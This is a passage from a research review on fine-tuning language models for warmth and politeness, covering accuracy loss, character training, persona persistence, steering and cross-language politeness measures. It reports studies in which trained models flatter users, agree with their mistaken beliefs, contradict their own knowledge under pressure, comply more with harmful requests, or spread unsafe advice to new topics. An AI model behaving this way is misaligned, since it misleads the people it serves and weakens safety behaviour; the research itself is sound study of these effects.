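| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

In Llama and Qwen models, warmth training changed how much the user's mood affected accuracy. When the user was sad, accuracy fell by about 1 point in the original Qwen and about 12 points in the warm version. In Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the accuracy gap between the original and warm versions was smaller with a sad user than on plain questions, so their loss looks more like a change in default behavior. The press summary's figure of 10 to 30 points more errors therefore describes particular models and conditions, not the average.

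In the preprint's regression, warmth training raised the log-odds of an error by 0.43 on plain questions and by 0.69 when the user was sad, so its effect was larger with sadness on this scale too. The result was highly significant, but the regression probably overstates the certainty, because the models answered the same questions many times and it controlled only for the task, not for the individual question. With only five models, the fact that two departed from the pattern also matters more than the p-value suggests.

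### What the controls rule out

The team ran four sets of controls. First, they tested whether training had damaged the models in general. On a broad multiple-choice exam and on school maths problems, warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on the exam. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A general loss of ability or of safety training is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' results.

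Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, which could have affected their error rate. Longer replies had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the difference in length would account for only about half a point. The regression still showed an effect of 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and free of emotion. The team trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' error rates in every condition, and significantly lower in 79% of conditions. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in large models. But the GPT-4o comparison is less well controlled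 than the others, because the cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

Finally, the team gave three original models a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asking them to be warm. This caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses. When the question included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

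### Training without a change of tone

Training a model to sound cold also changes its tone, so it doesn't show what happens when the tone stays the same. Shi and colleagues tested this by training three models, each with about 8 billion weights, on either the original replies from 15,870 conversations from the same source or warm rewrites of those replies. All the models received rank-16 LoRA adapters with identical settings.

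Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models and the tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

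This objection is serious for the Nature study's results on small models. Llama-8B was the only model to lose accuracy on the general exam, and the study had no cold version of it. The objection is weaker for larger models. Warm and cold versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B were trained on the same conversations with the same settings, so a mismatch between conversations and test questions would have affected both, but only the warm versions lost much accuracy.

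The new experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy. The original models already agreed with the user's opinions about 94% to 96% of the time in its test, which left almost no room for an increase. The team also did not test how the models trained on original replies respond to sad users, where the Nature study found its largest gap.

A second experiment used 4,803 training examples based on the kinds of task in the tests, with warm replies written by GPT-4o. After this training, Llama kept its accuracy on all three factual tests, and the other two models lost at most 3 points on any of them, perhaps partly because the models hardly became warmer. On a five-point scale of empathy in counselling, Llama gained 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm conversations, and Qwen's score fell.

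Yet all three models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, which compares what a model says when pushed towards a falsehood with what it says otherwise. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. Every model was more honest when trained on the same questions with a tone suited to each kind of task than when trained to be uniformly warm. A model can keep its knowledge and still become more likely to contradict it under pressure. However, the prompts in this test include requests for persuasive articles about conspiracy theories, so the models may just have become more likely to follow instructions.

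### A changed norm or a kind of speaker?

The part of the effect that does come from warmth has two possible explanations. Training may have changed a norm, so that the model now gives more weight to harmony when it conflicts with truth. Or training may have led the model to imitate a particular kind of speaker. In the text that models learn from, people who write like close friends may also agree more and check claims less, so a model that learns to sound like them would pick up those habits too.

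If training changed only how the model weighs kindness against accuracy, errors should increase only where the truth is unwelcome. Errors do increase more when users are sad or mistaken, but they also increase on plain trivia questions, such as which word can mean either a musical instrument or a quarter bottle of champagne, where a wrong answer spares nobody's feelings. Imitating a chatty speaker who is careless with facts would explain these errors, but so would ordinary damage from fine-tuning, particularly in small models.

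The training data also support the view that fine-tuning selected a habit the models already had. GPT-4o had instructions to keep every fact when it rewrote the replies. If it followed them, no example showed a speaker giving up the truth to please someone, so the models must have learned that habit in earlier training. This argument depends on the quality of the rewriting, however, and the team checked only 50 replies. The instructions also asked GPT-4o to reassure people and validate their feelings, which may have softened some corrections.

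The general tests and the adjustment for length rule out other causes but fit both explanations. Cold training gives some support to selection. According to the preprint, it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, although the new replies differed only in style. A model that had switched to a terse expert's manner might well become more careful.

The system prompt results also support selection, because the prompt changed the answers without changing any weights. Under the warm prompt, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 10.3 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost 3.7 when the user was both sad and mistaken, which is what a trade-off between truth and harmony would produce. The model evidently already had a way of speaking that included this trade-off.

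Other work suggests that models do associate agreeable characters with agreement. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters endorsed users' opinions more often, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, more agreeable characters endorsed them less often. Most models also agreed less when playing a character than when answering as themselves, so giving a model a persona does not alone make it sycophantic.

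A model can also be warm without agreeing when instructed to. *FIGS* (2026) tested four recent models with a prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and told them to hold their position under pressure. GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%. They still acknowledged what users had disclosed about themselves at least as reliably as before. A purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, but the models then often failed to acknowledge those disclosures.

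The two explanations are therefore compatible. The warm models probably weigh truth against harmony differently, and they probably acquired that weighting as part of the speaker they learned to imitate. A politeness adapter trained on examples of gentle requests therefore risks making a model gentler about correcting mistakes too, even if no example shows that behaviour, as with emergent misalignment.

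### Warmth and refusing harmful requests

If warmth makes a model more agreeable, it could also make the model less willing to refuse. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on conversations from the same source, rewritten to be warm by the Nature study's method. They conclude that warmth training weakens safety behaviour, but their results are mixed. On their main test, two models complied with harmful requests more often after the training and two complied less often. On a second test, only one model got worse.

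They then had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. In seven of eight comparisons, models trained on these conversations complied with harmful requests less often than models trained on ordinary warm replies. They still scored as warmer than the original models, although for Llama and Mistral the gain was only about half that from ordinary warmth training. A similar change to mental-health conversations reduced compliance in all eight comparisons.

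A third set of conversations combined the blunt users' messages with the assistant's original replies. This tests warmth more cleanly because only the replies differed. On the main test, the warm and calming replies led to more compliance than the original ones in three of the four models. The models split evenly on the second test. The new data therefore reduced warmth's effect on compliance in these models but may not have eliminated it.

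To explain the improvement, Cheung and Yang looked in the models' activations for a direction that corresponds to warmth and another for compliance. If the two point the same way, making a model warmer should also make it more compliant. They measured the overlap by the absolute value of the cosine similarity (0 means unrelated). It was between 0.021 and 0.037 after ordinary warmth training, and between 0.017 and 0.051 after training on the new data. These differences are too small to explain much. Two random directions have a cosine of around 0.016 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical for models of this size. Ordinary warmth training had also reduced the overlap from its original level, but the overlap should have increased if this explanation were right.

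These results seem to conflict with the Nature study, in which warm models refused about as often as the originals. The training settings may explain part of the difference. Cheung and Yang used rank-32 adapters and a peak learning rate 20 times as high, on mostly smaller models. They also did not train models on the unchanged conversations for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of strong fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues did make that comparison. Training on warm data lowered the share of safe replies by 2 to 4 points, while the effect of training on the original replies ranged from a 3-point rise to a 6-point fall.

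The two teams also counted refusals differently. Ibrahim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a reply began to answer the request or showed willingness to answer it. Cheung and Yang searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as harmful. If a warm model declined in its own words, this search would count the reply as harmful. It would also count a confused reply that begins with an apology as a refusal. Some of the apparent change in safety could therefore be a change in phrasing.

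On this evidence, warmth does not by itself make a model unsafe, and the harm it does depends heavily on the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, such as those of skilled therapists. A politeness adapter could similarly be trained on examples in which a considerate speaker tells a sad friend that they are wrong, or turns down a manager's request. Tests of the adapter should include the same situations, because an accuracy test with plain questions would have shown almost no change in Llama-8B.

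## Does the change hold on new topics and when the model is told to drop it?

Training models to be warm in everyday conversations also changed how they answered trivia and medical questions, so a trained manner can spread well beyond its examples. If a politeness adapter has changed a norm, its effect should also appear on topics absent from training and persist when someone tells the model to speak normally. Researchers have tested both predictions on whole personas, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant, but not on requests.

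### Training a character

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately shape the character of their assistants, a process known as character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. The remorseful persona, which apologises constantly and asks for reassurance, comes closest to a style of politeness. The team trained each persona in four steps:

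1. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then taught a rank-64 adapter to prefer the larger model's replies.
3. The adapted model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters and biographies, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.
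4. They used SFT to train another rank-64 adapter on these 12,000 transcripts, and merged the two adapters.

In every DPO pair, the preferred reply is the one that shows the persona, whoever is asking, so training does little to teach the model to adjust to the listener. The constitutions do allow for context to some extent, since the humorous persona may tease only if the teasing stays respectful. But the model can learn such distinctions only if the larger model's replies show them.

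### Which trait the model picks

Models' descriptions of their own personality correspond only weakly to how people perceive the models, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits the models chose to adopt. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of about 150, and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air inferred the chosen trait from the answer.

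The team used 25,000 such answers to give each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A trait gains points when the model picks it over another, and gains more if the other trait has a high score. On the standard Elo scale, the model would pick a trait with a 200-point lead about 76% of the time.

Before training, the three models had different preferences. Qwen tended to be formal and methodical, Llama colloquial and Gemma excitable. The average rank correlation between their lists of traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also lowered the scores of opposing traits, such as arrogance, even though the constitutions mainly described what the model should be like.

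Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because all three models had been trained to imitate the same larger model, which also judged the results. The test still shows that two small adapters can override much of the manner a model gets from its developer. It doesn't show whether the new manner depends on the listener, because each score averages over all the messages. Separate scores for messages from managers and from friends could test this. If the model had learned a norm, "formal" should lead "colloquial" by more with managers.

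### Telling the model to stop

Maiya and colleagues next tried to make the models drop their personas. Each model answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicted which of the eleven personas each reply expressed. The team scored these predictions with F1, which is 1 when the classifier identifies every reply by a persona and attributes no other replies to it.

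They compared the adapters with two other ways of producing a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, and activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, as in the experiments with persona vectors. With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. The adapters did best on average, and the full training did better than DPO alone.

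This result is good evidence that the persona had become the model's default, but weaker evidence that the persona persists when the model is clearly told to drop it. About half of the instructions don't clearly ask the model to change. One is to respond only in the way "that feels most like you", which a sarcastic reply obeys if training has made sarcasm the model's usual manner. Others, such as "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY", do conflict with the persona, but the team averaged the scores over all eight. The comparison also favours adapters in one respect, because an instruction to ignore earlier stylistic instructions directly cancels a system prompt, while an adapter contains no instructions to ignore.

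The classifier also had to choose one of the eleven personas, so a trace of sarcasm may have been enough for a correct guess. F1 therefore measures how recognisable a persona is, not how strongly the model expresses it.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply, so the trained model had an example of the ordinary assistant manner in its context. The table gives the F1 scores for this test, followed by how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained models' replies more coherent than those from the rival methods.

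| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the second reply, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 on the second reply, DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Models with only the DPO training went back to their ordinary manner more often than models that also had the SFT stage. Maiya and colleagues credit the difference to the SFT transcripts in which the models reflect on themselves. But those transcripts also included long conversations, which the DPO data lacked, and the SFT stage gave the models more training. Either could have helped a persona last into a second turn.

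The training affected accuracy unevenly across the three models. On a test of common misconceptions, the loving persona lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.4%, while Llama's fell by half a point and Gemma's rose by 2.7 points. Warmth is probably not the cause of Qwen's drop, though the drop resembles the damage from warmth training. A candid persona, whose constitution favours telling hard truths, lowered Qwen's score almost as much, to 47.9%.

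### A persistent style can be a uniform one

A remorseful assistant that apologises to a child and a judge in exactly the same way could pass all of these tests. The tests can also miss a norm that has survived. For example, a model with a politeness adapter that is told to be blunt might become more direct with everyone but still take more care with managers than with friends. A classifier could then fail to detect the polite manner, even though the model still adjusts its politeness to the listener.

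*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to stop adopting certain personas, including an impolite one, even when instructed to in a system prompt. Another model then rewrote each of 50 questions five times to try to bring the personas back. The suppression score stayed at 100 for the impolite persona but fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for the sycophantic one. The impolite persona also stayed almost fully suppressed over five turns of conversation. But assistants are seldom rude to begin with, so this training reinforced an existing tendency. An adapter that makes a courteous model blunter has to work against that tendency, so its effect may be easier to undo.

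### Standing by a claim

A model can also keep a persona's manner while abandoning the persona's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. They attributed a claim to the model that the character would have believed but that is now known to be false, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

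One version of Llama 3.3 70B, trained with SFT on 300 in-character answers using a rank-64 adapter, identified itself as the character 98% of the time but defended the character's outdated claims only 14% of the time. A version that had gone through the open character training pipeline defended them 62% of the time. The SFT version defended 65% of the character's claims that are still true, so it did not simply give in to any challenge.

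The team also used linear probes to test whether the model's activations for the false claims resembled those for true statements. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, SFT raised the outdated claims' score by 0.05, and character training raised it by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, the broad change that follows training on harmful examples, raised the score of its most typical false claims by 0.28.

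The two versions of Llama sounded about equally like a character from the past but differed greatly in how firmly they kept to its views. The cause could be the training method or the amount of training, since the full pipeline normally uses far more text than 300 answers. The persona's system prompt also stayed in place throughout, so the experiment tested pressure from a user and not an instruction to drop the role. An equivalent test for politeness would have a model write a blunt request to a close friend and then tell it that the request sounds rude. The model might explain that friends talk this way if its norm is firm, or apologise and add "please" if it has only a blunt style.

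### Steering as a rival to adapters

An adapter is worth training mainly if it can produce changes that steering can't. Even a rank-one adapter can learn to make a larger change when the listener is a manager, while steering adds the same vector whoever the listener is. Later layers may respond differently to that vector in different contexts, but steering doesn't train them to do so usefully. Conditional steering applies the vector only in certain contexts, but the experimenter has to choose them.

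In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the intended behaviour. For personality traits such as agreeableness, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For stock characters such as pirates, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7. Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third method but didn't report results for it, so their results don't show how adapters compare with steering or prompting.

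Results for the style category varied by behaviour. Steering could make the model put double spaces between words or sentences, but it was often worse than a prompt at making the model write in capital letters. In a separate test of steering strength, style cues and stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits, so the ranking of the categories seems to depend on how strongly the model is steered.

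Steering also reduced the answers' average relevance to the question to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence to 49.3, from about 88. A steered model may therefore sound agreeable while ignoring what the user asked. Bas and Novak steered only one layer, and choosing a better layer for each behaviour might have reduced these losses. Steering is also generally difficult to tune. Maiya and colleagues had to set its strength by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, and Qwen's poor result might partly reflect that choice.

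Tone seems to be one of the easier things to steer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences on two models, and both formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable in each. When the team used vectors built from short questions to steer emails and summaries, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, and a few became stronger. Different models judged the short answers and the longer tasks, so some of the change may come from the judges. Even so, we can't assume that a vector that makes chat replies more courteous will do the same for emails.

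### From one topic to another

Adapters have the same problem when the topic changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in how far a trained behaviour spreads. They used SFT to give one of two personas to five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the sycophantic one agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The team varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the adapter's rank and other settings, then recorded how often each resulting model showed the persona on the training topic and on other topics, such as cooking or finance.

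The two rates were related by nearly a straight line once the team put them on a probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate on the training topic and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate on another topic. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has the given percentage of the area to its left. It turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Like log-odds, this scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

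For sycophancy, the lines lay close to $y = x$, with $\alpha$ about 0 and $\beta$ about 1. A model that is sycophantic in 84% of its answers about law has a position of 1 on the scale, so its predicted position for finance is also 1, or 84%. When the team predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for each persona.

The unsafe persona spread less completely, and models differed more. After training on extreme sports, OLMo-3 7B had a slope of only 0.16 for medical advice, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The rates also depended heavily on the judge. Under a stricter rubric, 4% of the medical and DIY answers counted as unsafe instead of 25%, although the slopes remained similar.

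Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope. A lower learning rate, for instance, reduced unsafe advice on new topics mainly by reducing it on the training topic too. Using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning also made little difference to the slope, at most 0.13 for Qwen2.5 14B. A small adapter therefore does not reliably confine a behaviour to its training topic.

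### Which layers spread the behaviour

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope for unsafe advice by training only three consecutive layers. When they trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, a new topic, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

For example, suppose that both versions give unsafe DIY advice 16% of the time when they give unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, so both lines have $\alpha = -1$. If further training raises the medical rate to 98%, the version trained in its early layers gives unsafe DIY advice 60% of the time ($-1 + 2 \times 0.63 = 0.26$ on the probit scale), compared with 40% for the version trained in its late layers ($-1 + 2 \times 0.37 = -0.26$).

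The real lines can start from different points, so comparing slopes is not enough to tell which version spreads the behaviour less. The team also compared pairs of models that had learned the behaviour about equally well on the training topic. Late-layer training led to less unsafe advice on new topics in 63% of comparisons, but the median difference was only 2 points. The median difference was 28 points among pairs in which both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the training topic. The choice of layers therefore matters mostly once a model has learned the behaviour well.

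The same pattern appeared when the team trained Qwen2.5 14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored its answers against reference answers, so the effect isn't limited to harmful behaviour or to results graded by another model. But it did not appear for sycophancy, which spread about equally whichever layers the team trained.

Sycophancy is closer to politeness than dangerous advice is, since both concern how a speaker treats the listener's wishes. By analogy, a general habit of softening requests would probably carry over from office emails to other topics, whichever layers the adapter changes. The analogy needs caution, though, because in both of the sycophancy training examples that Mukherjee and colleagues show, the user gives a first name and then states a belief. If the test questions follow the same template, the models may have learned to endorse whatever comes after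 "I believe", and changing the topic would hardly matter. A politeness test should therefore change the form of the scenarios as well as their subject.

The slope $\beta$ measures how far a behaviour spreads between topics, while context weighting, the slope for power in the equation for directness, measures how much a model adjusts to the listener. An adapter that softens every request could have a $\beta$ of 1 and no sensitivity to power. To apply the method to norms, an experimenter would train many adapters on requests at work, estimate each one's slope for power there and in requests to neighbours or landlords, and plot the two slopes against each other. If they rose together, the models would be carrying over a rule about power. If the slope for power stayed flat outside work, the models would have learned to adjust to power only at work.

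## How can politeness be compared across languages in a model's output?

Testing whether a politeness norm holds in a second language requires a measure that means the same thing in both languages, which a count of polite forms does not. Matsumoto's example "Today is Saturday" showed that Japanese speakers have to choose a level of formality in every sentence, so even a flat refusal such as *ikimasen* ("I'm not going") can have a formal ending. Korean verb endings offer six styles for addressing a listener, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation of banking app* (2026), although two are becoming less common. English verbs have no such endings, so an English reply can be courteous without any polite forms.

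### One request in three languages

Suppose an employee asks a manager, Mr Sato, to check a report by tomorrow. A coder can use House and Kádár's categories to describe the request under the same headings in each language.

| | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Mr Sato, could you check the report by tomorrow? | Herr Sato, könnten Sie den Bericht bis morgen prüfen? | Satō-buchō, ashita made ni hōkokusho o go-kakunin itadakenai deshō ka? |
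| Formality | Title and surname | Title, surname and formal *Sie* | Surname and job title (*buchō*), honorific *go-*, humble verb *itadaku* ("receive"), polite *deshō* |
| Directness | Query preparatory, about the hearer's action | Query preparatory, about the hearer's action | Query preparatory, about the speaker receiving a favour |
| Mitigation | "Could" instead of "can" | *Könnten* instead of *können* | Negative question, tentative *deshō* |

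The strategy is the same in all three languages, though a count of polite forms would be much higher for Japanese. *Deshō* appears twice because it is both polite and tentative, so coders also have to agree in advance whether one word can count under two headings.

The English speaker could make the same request of a friend by dropping only the name. The German speaker would have to replace *Sie* with *du*, and the Japanese speaker would need a plainer verb, as in *kakunin shite kurenai?*, which is still a query preparatory. A university handout, *17 politeness dimensions*, compares the Japanese choice of ending to the choice between two words for "you" in other languages. In both German and Japanese, a manager would expect the polite form, so using it shows no special care.

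Experimenters can therefore compare strategies across languages, but they should compare markers only within a language. For German, they could measure how often a model uses *Sie* with managers and with friends, and how often native speakers do. The slope for power in the equation for directness is less useful for markers like *Sie*. If native speakers nearly always use the formal marker with managers and almost never with friends, the slope is too steep to estimate well, and percentages are easier to interpret.

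### Markers can change without the strategy

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, applied House and Kádár's categories to a model's translations. American employees of a technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. One requested a deadline extension, and the others refused an invitation to an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data and gave thanks for an approved proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts:

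1. The simple prompt only told it to translate.
2. The reader prompt added that a US subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone that would sound natural.
3. The etiquette prompt also explained Japanese business manners, including job titles, set opening and closing phrases, and a preference for indirectness.

The table adds up the codes for all five emails.

| Code | English originals | Simple prompt | Reader prompt | Etiquette prompt |
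|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles or roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Explicit perspective ("I", "you", "we", "people") | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upgraders | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Downgraders | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Direct strategies, out of all coded | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

Tenzer and colleagues conclude that as the prompts became more specific, four of their six categories moved towards Japanese patterns: forms of address, perspective, upgraders and supportive moves. The upgraders mostly strengthened apologies and thanks, so they made the emails more deferential, not more forceful. The types of downgrader changed, with more self-criticism such as "my failure to check properly", but their use did not rise steadily. The level of directness hardly changed.

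The forms of address fit this account best. With the simple prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added *-san* or *-sama*. With the reader prompt it switched to surnames, and with the etiquette prompt it added job titles. Perspective changed in a single step with the translation into Japanese. Even the simple prompt's translations left out the pronouns that Japanese speakers normally omit, and more specific prompts changed almost nothing further.

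The etiquette prompt stated that Japanese business communication is often indirect. GPT-4.5 adopted Japanese markers in those translations, but every strategy the coder identified was direct, such as a statement of what the writer wants.

This is a small study, with one translation per email and prompt, and only four to six coded strategies in each column. One native speaker coded all the translations. The task also made a change of strategy less likely, because turning "I'm writing to request a two-day extension" into a hint would risk losing the request. The experiment varied the prompt, not the weights, so it doesn't show what an adapter would do. But an adapter could have the same effect, and anyone relying on a score based on markers would mistake that effect for a new norm.

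The total number of softeners would have been misleading too. The reader prompt produced the fewest downgraders, yet 50 native speakers rated its translations as more appropriate than the simple prompt's, at 5.72 against 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The etiquette prompt's translations scored 5.83, not significantly higher than the reader prompt's. The researchers averaged ratings of politeness, directness and formality into this one score, so it can't be used to tell whether the raters minded the unchanged directness.

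### Choosing an honorific and keeping to it

Hindi and Bengali speakers have to choose a level of respect even when talking about people who aren't present. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi with an honorific and *vaha chikitsak hai* without one. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined who receives honorifics in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, using GPT-4o to label the articles. They found honorifics in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

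In both Hindi and Bengali, famous people and gods tended to receive honorifics, while children, foreigners and notorious people were less likely to. Both languages require this kind of choice, but they differed most clearly over gender, which affected the choice much more in Hindi. In Hindi, 82% of articles about men used honorifics, compared with 68% of articles about women. In Bengali, the shares were 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai, for example, receives honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. In a regression that included the other attributes, the gap between men and women was 0.79 in log-odds in Hindi and 0.19 in Bengali.

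The team then had six models write paragraphs about people with given attributes, such as age and fame. The models wrote either directly in Hindi or Bengali, or in English and then translated the result. Translation is harder in one respect, because an English sentence like "she is a doctor" carries no honorific and the model has to infer from the rest of the text whether to add one. When the prompt included a name, GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi translations, far below the Wikipedia rate, but its choices depended strongly on fame, age and whether the subject was a god, much as they do on Wikipedia. Without a name, its use of honorifics varied less with the subject's fame and gender.

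Mukherjee and colleagues also report that, when writing directly, most models used more honorifics than Bengali Wikipedia. But their comparison swaps the two Wikipedia rates, giving Bengali the lower one, so the mistake may explain some of the apparent excess.

Wikipedia is also a questionable standard. A model that matched Hindi Wikipedia would use fewer honorifics for women than for men, as its editors do, but Hindi speakers may not think that is right. When the team asked a few native experts which forms they would use, the experts disagreed with each other and with Wikipedia. The type of text matters too. In a preliminary check of 100 Japanese and 100 Korean articles, the team found mostly neutral forms, although both languages have rich honorific systems.

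A model also needs to keep its level of politeness consistent. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoCar* with 11 models acting as Korean in-car assistants. They told each model which of three styles to use and marked a reply as wrong if even one sentence was in another style.

| Style | Typical use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* | Formal and polite, as in a safety alert | 66% |
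| *Haeyo* | Informal but polite, the default for many assistants | 55% |
| *Hae* | Casual, between close friends | 87% |

Most errors came from mixing the two polite styles, which a general politeness score would probably miss. Results varied widely between models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 86% on *haeyo* and Llama 3.3 70B only 20%. Models from Korean developers had no clear advantage, since Kakao's Kanana scored 7%.

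Models used as judges had the same difficulty. Across eight judges, agreement with human labels averaged 69%. The team then added a rule that rejects a reply if any sentence ending belongs to the wrong style, before a model judges the rest. Agreement rose to 94%. For *hapsyo*, GPT-5-mini's agreement rose from 48% to 100%, though on only 54 replies.

Such a rule is easy to run and inspect, but it works only for Korean and can't identify every style even there. For example, *hamnida* ("does") belongs to the *hapsyo* style and *handa* is a plain form common in writing, but both end in *-da*. The test also measures whether a model can follow an instruction about style, not whether it would choose the right style for a passenger. A model needs both abilities, because an adapter that teaches it when to use *hapsyo* will have little visible effect if the model switches to *haeyo* after two sentences.

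### Speaking, understanding and reacting

The eight-culture benchmark by Havaldar and colleagues tests whether a model can pick a suitable reply, not how politely it would write one. It combines six situations, such as offering food or giving criticism, with eight relationships, such as neighbours or a boss and an employee. For each of the 48 conversations, the model chooses from five replies for a named country. All the replies are in English, which avoids comparing politeness markers across languages but leaves the model's behaviour in other languages untested.

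Averaged over five models, accuracy was 64% for America and the Netherlands, between 52% and 59% for Japan, Korea, China, Mexico and Nigeria, and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms, but the scoring makes this less certain. In one example, they round the accepted range of 1.25 to 2.67 so that replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct. A model picking at random from the five replies would be right 60% of the time. Countries whose raters disagreed more have wider ranges and therefore easier tests. Each model's score for a country also has a margin of error of about 14 points, because it is based on 48 conversations.

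The raters' own choices are more informative about context. Indian raters favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, so their preference depended on the relationship. Nigerian raters preferred people to insist that a guest accept food or gifts whatever the relationship, which is more like a default. These patterns are tentative because there were only three raters per country.

Understanding politeness is another separate ability. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) tested whether six models could recognise mock politeness in Chinese, in which a remark is polite in form but insulting in context. In one example, a friend who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant is told that he has shown the place great respect by coming at all when he is so busy. The models classified 100 dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. About 60 of the dialogues came from sources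 such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated.

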